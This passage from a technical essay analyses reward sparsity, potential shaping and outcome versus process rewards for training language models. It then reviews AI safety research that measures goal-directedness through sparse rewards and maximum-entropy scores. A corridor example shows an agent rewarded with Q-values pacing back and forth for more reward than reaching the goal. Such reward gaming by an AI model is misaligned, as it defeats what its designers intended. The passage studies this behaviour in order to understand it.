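Malegaonkar and colleagues propose two definitions to replace the frequency of rewards. Both use reward machines, which are simple automata that read an episode's events, move between a finite number of internal states and output rewards. A machine encodes a task if it gives every policy the right expected return. It is perfect if its internal state and the current observation predict the next observation and reward as well as the full history does.

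A reward is structurally sparse if some machine can encode it without being perfect, or if no machine can encode it at all. MysteryPath's sparse reward is structurally sparse because a machine with a single internal state can output 1 at the goal without tracking the path, even though the agent has to remember the path to get there. If every machine that encodes the reward is perfect, the reward is structurally dense. All rewards in the corridor are structurally dense because the agent sees which state it is in and has nothing to remember.

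A reward is potentially sparse if shaping could improve the policy based only on the immediate reward.

If a reward is dense in both senses, this short-sighted policy is provably optimal. Shaping with V\* always makes the short-sighted policy optimal, so if no potential can improve on the short-sighted policy for the unshaped reward, that policy must already be optimal.

Potential sparsity can differ between equivalent rewards, whereas the smallest L0 count in a shaping class is the same for all of them. The arrival reward is potentially sparse and its advantage form isn't, which is consistent with the number of sweeps each one needs. Potential sparsity is therefore a better candidate than density for a kind of sparsity that is a property of the reward as written and affects learning.

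Potential sparsity does not measure learning speed, however. In another task from Malegaonkar and colleagues, the agent sees ten symbols and has to repeat them in reverse order. One reward gives 0.1 for each correct symbol, and the other gives the same total at the end. The episode stops at the first mistake in both cases. According to Malegaonkar and colleagues, the two rewards differ in potential sparsity, but agents with one type of memory network, the GRU, succeeded 91% of the time with the reward for each symbol and 90% with the reward at the end. The two rates were also within two percentage points of each other for the other four memory networks. A likely reason is that the delay is short and the final total still shows how many symbols the agent got right.

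### Final answers and reasoning steps

Developers who train language models to solve problems face the same choice. An outcome reward scores only the final answer, while a process reward scores each step of the reasoning. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the outcome reward as a sparse reward in an MDP. The state is the question plus the text generated so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the reward is zero until the last token.

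Only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so the state already determines the running total of rewards. Without discounting, moving reward between tokens is therefore potential shaping, as in RUDDER, which adds the running total to the state. Any split of a final score over the tokens leaves the optimal policy unchanged, as long as the shares add up to the score and each share depends only on the text up to and including its token.

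The training method can also spread a sparse reward across tokens. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* uses GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the standard deviation. Every token in an answer gets the result. If two of eight answers are correct, each token of a correct answer gets about 1.73 and each token of a wrong one about −0.58. The signal is dense, but it doesn't locate the error in a wrong answer. If all eight answers are wrong, every score equals the average, so the group provides no signal.

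One can find the mistake by having a model finish a partial answer many times and measuring how often it succeeds. Suppose its chance of success is 0.4 at the start, 0.6 after the first step and 0.2 after the second, and the final answer is wrong. Rewarding each step by the change in this chance gives 0.2, −0.4 and −0.2, which singles out the second step. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that this reward is safe whichever policy μ finishes the answers. The step reward is μ's advantage function, which is the outcome reward shaped with μ's value function.

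The choice of μ still affects how useful the reward is. If μ almost never succeeds, its estimated chance of success stays near zero until the end, so the step reward is almost as sparse as the outcome reward.

Some methods reward each step with the chance of success, which is a Q-value, instead of the change in that chance. Jia and colleagues construct an example in which the best policy for this reward falls short of the optimum by at least 1/3, on a scale where total rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the corridor, an agent that earns Q\* for each move gets 0.81 for stepping from state 3 back to state 2 and 0.9 for returning. It does better by repeating this forever, which is worth about 8.5, than by entering the goal, which earns 1.

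Other recent methods vary in how well they preserve the policies that are optimal under the outcome reward. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for the software around a fixed language model, proves the shaping theorem for potentials that vary over time and are zero at the end. It also proves that bonuses for particular patterns of actions can change which policies are optimal. Its experiments set every potential to zero, so they test only the final reward. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes using a learned prediction of how much text remains as the potential. It notes that the usual guarantee requires a fixed potential and does not apply directly if the prediction and the policy are updated together.

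*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) splits the final reward among the parts of an answer using Shapley values, a method from game theory that credits each part with its average contribution. It states a theorem that any mixture of these rewards and the original final reward has the same optimal policies as the original. Shapley values add up to the final reward (minus the score of an empty answer), which is the property that matters here. However, a token's contribution can depend on the text after it, so the result may be return-equivalent to the final reward, like RUDDER's redistribution, without being an ordinary reward on states and actions.

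*Beyond Imitation* (2025) gets its token rewards from demonstrations instead of outcomes. It uses the log-probabilities of a model trained on example answers, which it argues are a shaped version of the task reward. Cao and colleagues prove the same relation for maximum-entropy policies, so it depends on the demonstrators following such a policy. To stabilise training, the method then subtracts the log-probabilities of an earlier version of the model. In general, that subtraction isn't potential shaping.

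Other methods tie their rewards less closely to the outcome reward. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a model on final outcomes to estimate the chance of a correct answer, then labels each step by whether the estimate drops by more than a threshold. These labels no longer add up to the outcome, so a reward built from them can change the optimal policy. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026) derives token rewards from a copy of the policy that sees extra information during training. Its stated aim is to preserve the direction in which the outcome changes each whole trajectory's probability, which is not the same as preserving the optimal policy.

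### How much data outcome rewards require

Jia and colleagues also ask whether learning from final outcomes alone takes more data. They first consider a fixed set of recorded episodes. Their method fits step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals, adds them to the data, and runs any standard algorithm on the result. Different step rewards can produce the same totals, but the method needs only each policy's expected return.

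The obvious worry is that the new policy may produce episodes that are rare in the data. Suppose that an episode has 20 steps with two actions each, and the data come from random choices. A policy that always picks the first action takes each individual action twice as often as the data do, but produces its complete sequence about a million times as often. Jia and colleagues prove that the error depends on the ratio for individual state-action pairs (here 2), not the ratio for whole sequences. More precisely, with n episodes of H steps, the error in a policy's estimated return is at most of order

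H^(3/2) √(C log(N/δ)/n)

where C is the largest such ratio, N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed probability of failure. They conclude that, apart from factors that grow polynomially with H, outcome data are no harder to learn from than step data. Any gap seen in practice would then probably come from the algorithms.

The result is less reassuring for language models. When the state contains all the earlier text, reaching a state means producing that exact text, so the two ratios become essentially the same. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their analysis of learning from preferences. The guarantees for outcome and step data are still similar, but learning from either may require an enormous number of examples.

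The comparison changes when the agent has to collect its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes alone if a fixed distribution can cover the situations that different policies reach. But the paper also constructs a problem with only two steps, known transition probabilities, and a reward that depends on d unknown parameters. In this problem, an agent that sees the reward for each step can get within ε of the optimum after about d²/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, while one that sees only the total reward needs exponentially many in d.

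## Sparse rewards as a measure of goal-directedness

Some researchers use sparse rewards to study whether a system pursues goals. This matters in AI safety because many worries about advanced AI concern systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend. Showing that a system's behaviour maximises some reward isn't enough to show that it pursues goals, because every policy, even one chosen at random, maximises some reward on actions.

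Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, propose counting the rewards for which a policy is optimal, giving more weight to simple ones. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, develops this idea and treats a reward as simple if it is sparse. Both works came out of the Astra Fellowship, a programme for AI safety research.

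### Three ways to draw a policy

The measure compares three ways of drawing a policy at random:

- Uniform policy sampling picks a random action in each state.
- Uniform reward sampling gives every transition a random reward between −1 and 1, then picks an optimal policy for that reward.
- Uniform sparsity sampling gives random rewards to only k transitions and zero to the rest, then picks an optimal policy.

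The goal-directedness of a policy π is a ratio of two of these probabilities, such as

G(π) = P(π | sparse reward) / P(π | random policy)

A ratio above 1 means π occurs more often as the solution to a sparse reward than by chance. One can also divide by P(π | dense reward), which is meant to isolate the effect of sparsity.

With 10 states and four actions there are about a million policies, too many to estimate each one's probability by counting how often it occurs. Xu and Rivera instead train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from two of the schemes. If the classifier gives a policy probability p of coming from the first scheme, then by Bayes' theorem the policy is p/(1 − p) times as likely under the first scheme as under the second, so a p of 0.8 gives a ratio of 4.

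The corridor has only eight deterministic policies, so we can calculate the ratios directly. For simplicity, let the sparse reward have a single nonzero entry. If the entry is positive, only one policy is optimal. For example, a positive reward for going right in state 2 makes the agent pace between states 2 and 3 forever. If the entry is negative, the agent only has to avoid that move, so four policies tie and we pick one at random. The figures for dense rewards are approximate.

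| Policy | Random policy | Dense reward | Sparse reward | Sparse / random | Sparse / dense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always go right | 12.5% | 11% | 14.6% | 1.17 | 1.3 |
| Pace between states 2 and 3 | 12.5% | 25% | 22.9% | 1.83 | 0.9 |

The two ratios rank the policies in opposite orders. Pacing scores higher against random policies because a positive reward on either of two moves produces it, while only a positive reward for entering G makes "always go right" uniquely optimal. Against dense rewards, "always go right" scores higher. Each policy is uniquely optimal for some reward with one nonzero entry, so the difference in their scores doesn't come from one policy needing a denser reward than the other.

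### What the ratio measures

We can compute the ratio without finding the agent's true reward, because each probability is an average over many rewards. This avoids the main difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning. It also means that shaping each sparse reward with a random potential would leave the ratio unchanged, even though almost all of the rewards would become dense. So the sparse scheme is best understood as drawing from shaping classes that have a sparse member.

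Random dense rewards almost never belong to such classes. By the earlier counting argument, a random dense reward with 10 states and four actions still has 30 nonzero entries out of 40 in its sparsest shaped form. But the classifier's only input is the policy, and a dense reward can have the same optimal policy as a much sparser one. In a task that never ends, any policy can be made uniquely optimal with only ten nonzero entries, by giving a reward of 1 for the policy's action in each state.

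A sparse explanation therefore always exists if ten entries out of 40 count as sparse. The ratio instead compares the share of randomly drawn sparse rewards that lead to the policy with the share under the other scheme. The first share depends on the distribution of rewards, how many entries are nonzero, and whether rewards are attached to states or to moves.

Equivalence also weakens an argument about short-sighted agents. Xu and Rivera suggest that policies that optimize only for the next reward will tend to have low goal-directedness, because many other policies would do equally well on the rewards that explain them. But the corridor agent that always goes right gets the same goal-directedness score whether it is planning three steps ahead for the arrival reward or reacting to the immediate reward in the advantage form.

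### Random environments

For the main experiment, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 MDPs with 10 states, four actions and γ = 0.9. Moves were deterministic, and every state had an action that left the agent where it was. They computed optimal policies for half of the MDPs and assigned random policies to the other half. Then they trained classifiers to distinguish the optimal policies from the random ones without using the rewards.

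The most useful feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state forever. The second was the number of states the agent could reach directly from those it visited, and the third was the number of steps before it entered a loop. Optimal policies stayed in the same state less often and passed through states that led directly to more others. Combining features raised accuracy by only about 0.01–0.04, and a small neural network did little better than logistic regression.

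Xu and Rivera connect these features to earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who found that optimal policies tend to keep options open in certain environments. The results support the narrower claim that solving for a random reward has detectable effects on the policy. They provide little evidence about sparsity, because dense rewards produced similar results.

The classifiers failed to distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones. Xu, Ngo and Soto report that the two schemes gave approximately equal results in their toy MDPs, but they find it a little surprising that the classifiers could tell each kind of policy from random policies and not from the other kind. But if the two schemes produce nearly the same policies, the ratio between them is close to 1 and there is little to detect. The sparse rewards also weren't very sparse. The number of nonzero entries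 was drawn uniformly from 1 to 40, so the average was 20.5, about twice as many as it takes to make any policy optimal.

The structure of the environment mattered too. When Xu and Rivera made the transition probabilities random and found optimal policies for 10,000 rewards, the most common policy appeared only one to three times, and greater sparsity didn't make the distribution less even. If these MDPs were the same size as the others, 10,000 draws from a million equally likely policies would give about the same result. Moderate differences in probability could go undetected in a sample this small, but there is no sign that a few policies dominate.

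### A taxi and a language model

A second experiment used Taxi, a standard test environment in which a taxi must pick up and drop off a passenger. Xu and Rivera trained 50 agents on sparse rewards, with about 1% of the 500 states rewarded, and 50 on dense rewards. This time, classifiers could separate the two groups, but it was harder to tell what they had learned to detect.

Taxi gives a reward of 20 for a correct delivery, −10 for an illegal pickup or drop-off, and −1 for any other step. With discounting, rewarding only the delivery gives the same optimal policies, because every wasted or illegal move delays the delivery. A test for sparse goals should therefore rate agents trained on Taxi's reward as sparse, but the classifiers rated them as strongly dense. Xu and Rivera attribute this to the delivery reward being available only once, whereas the sparsely rewarded agents in the training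 data could return to a good state repeatedly.

Xu and Rivera also changed 70–80 actions in each Taxi policy so that the agent got stuck in loops, but the ratings hardly moved. Swapping actions without changing which states were stopping points had no effect. They take this as strong evidence that the classifiers were responding to something like how often a policy stays put. They describe the generalisation tests in Taxi as inconclusive.

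For language models, they fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on school mathematics problems. The training loss covered one random token per text, ten random tokens, or all of them. They trained classifiers to judge sparsity from the models' internal activations, then tested the classifiers on models fine-tuned on a different set of problems. A classifier trained on the one-token and all-token models placed the ten-token models between them. Another, trained on the ten-token and all-token models, correctly rated the one-token models as sparser than both.

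This shows that the amount of training signal has a detectable effect that carries over to a second dataset. It is much less clear whether this effect has anything to do with goals. If every token is equally likely to be picked, the expected loss on one random token equals the average loss over the whole text. Both kinds of training then have the same objective, but one has a noisier signal, and the classifier may be detecting that noise. Xu and Rivera also warn that the classifier could be responding to quirks of their fine-tuning process, and they didn't test it on other types of model.

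They speculate that dense training signals might produce capable AI systems that are not goal-directed and are therefore easier to align. The equivalence results are a reason not to rely on density alone, since a dense reward can have the same optimal policy as a sparse one. A dense signal could still lead to a different system if training stops short of the optimum or the system generalises differently, but one would have to show this for the specific training method.

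### Does a payoff at every step make the test trivial?

In the comments on *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, a reader suggested a test for long-term goals that doesn't require sampling rewards. An agent that cares only about the far future receives no reward along the way, so the value of each state should equal the best expected value of the next state. The test checks whether any assignment of values to states fits both this equation and the policy.

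One of the post's authors objected that some value function always fits, since the setting specifies only a policy and an environment without rewards. The reader replied that this is true only if the equation allows a payoff at every step. The payoff term can absorb any behaviour, and it represents immediate rewards, not distant goals. Without it, some policies fail. Suppose an agent in state A moves to B when it could have stayed, and in B it moves back to A when it could have stayed. The first choice implies that B is worth more than A, and the second implies the opposite. (The reader added that one has to rule out indifference, because an agent that values all states equally could do anything.)

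The author accepted the point and suggested applying the test to a region of the environment where the agent earns a reward only by leaving. A coherent agent should take the shortest path to whichever exit it chooses, and the detours it is willing to make should imply a consistent ranking of the exits. It may still use different exits from different starting points, because several exits may be nearly equally good.

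Xu and Rivera credit the test without payoffs to John Wentworth's 2024 post *Coherence of Caches and Agents*. A later post, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024), uses a similar setting, in which the agent gets reward only for the state at some final time.

This notion of coherence differs from optimality for a sparse reward. The agent that moves back and forth between A and B fails the test, yet a single reward of 1 for moving from A to B makes its behaviour uniquely optimal. An L0 count of 1 therefore doesn't rule out the kind of behaviour the reader wanted to exclude. The test depends on whether the agent can collect the reward repeatedly along the way.

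Removing the payoff doesn't help measure a language model's goal-directedness if the state is the text so far. The model never returns to an earlier state, so its choices can't form a contradictory cycle. Sparsity doesn't help either, because for any given prompt, a single reward for the exact text that a deterministic model produces will explain its answer.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

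MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a given utility function predicts behaviour. In an MDP, the utility is the total reward over a fixed number of steps. For each level of expected utility that an agent could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. These are the maximum-entropy policies π_β, where β sets how strongly the agent favours high utility. The score, called MEG, is

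MEG(π) = max_β E_π Σ_t [log π_β(a_t|s_t) − log(1/|A|)]

The second term subtracts the accuracy of random guessing, so MEG is zero for a policy that acts at random. In the paper's example, a mouse can go towards a piece of cheese or away from it. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time has a MEG of 0.19, and one that always does so has the maximum MEG, log 2 (about 0.69).

MacDermott and colleagues prove that replacing a utility U with aU + b doesn't change MEG for any nonzero a, including negative values. A mouse that always avoids the cheese therefore scores as highly as one that always finds it. Both are very unlikely to behave that way by accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give the avoiding mouse a negative score instead.

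Without discounting, shaping doesn't change MEG either if the potential is zero when the episode ends, because shaping then shifts every policy's expected utility by the same amount. S'-redistribution also preserves MEG. MEG is therefore the same for all rewards in an equivalence class, even if their L0 counts differ.

Rewards that share only their optimal policy can have different MEG scores. For example, the corridor agent might start in state 1 and have exactly three moves, with no discounting. If it always goes right, its MEG is 3 log 2, or about 2.08, under both the arrival reward and the left penalty. If it goes right with probability 0.8 at every step, its MEG is 0.58 for the left penalty but only 0.44 for the arrival reward. These scores differ because the left penalty predicts an 80% chance of going right at every step, while the arrival reward predicts random behaviour once a wrong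 move has made the goal unreachable.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a small grid with a cliff, where the reward is 10 at the goal, −10 at the cliff and −1 on every other square. As they widened the goal from one square to four, the optimal policy's MEG for the true reward fell, because more policies did well and success became weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. The reward was nonzero on every square throughout, so its L0 count stayed the same and can't explain the decline. When they searched over many utility functions instead of using only the true reward, MEG stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path well.

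Searching over utility functions brings back the original problem, because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if utility can depend on the agent's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by restricting which variables the utility can depend on, for example to states. They mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative, and Xu and Rivera's preference for sparse rewards is one way to do that. Restricting the variables may make MEG misleadingly low if the agent pursues something the observer didn't think to include.
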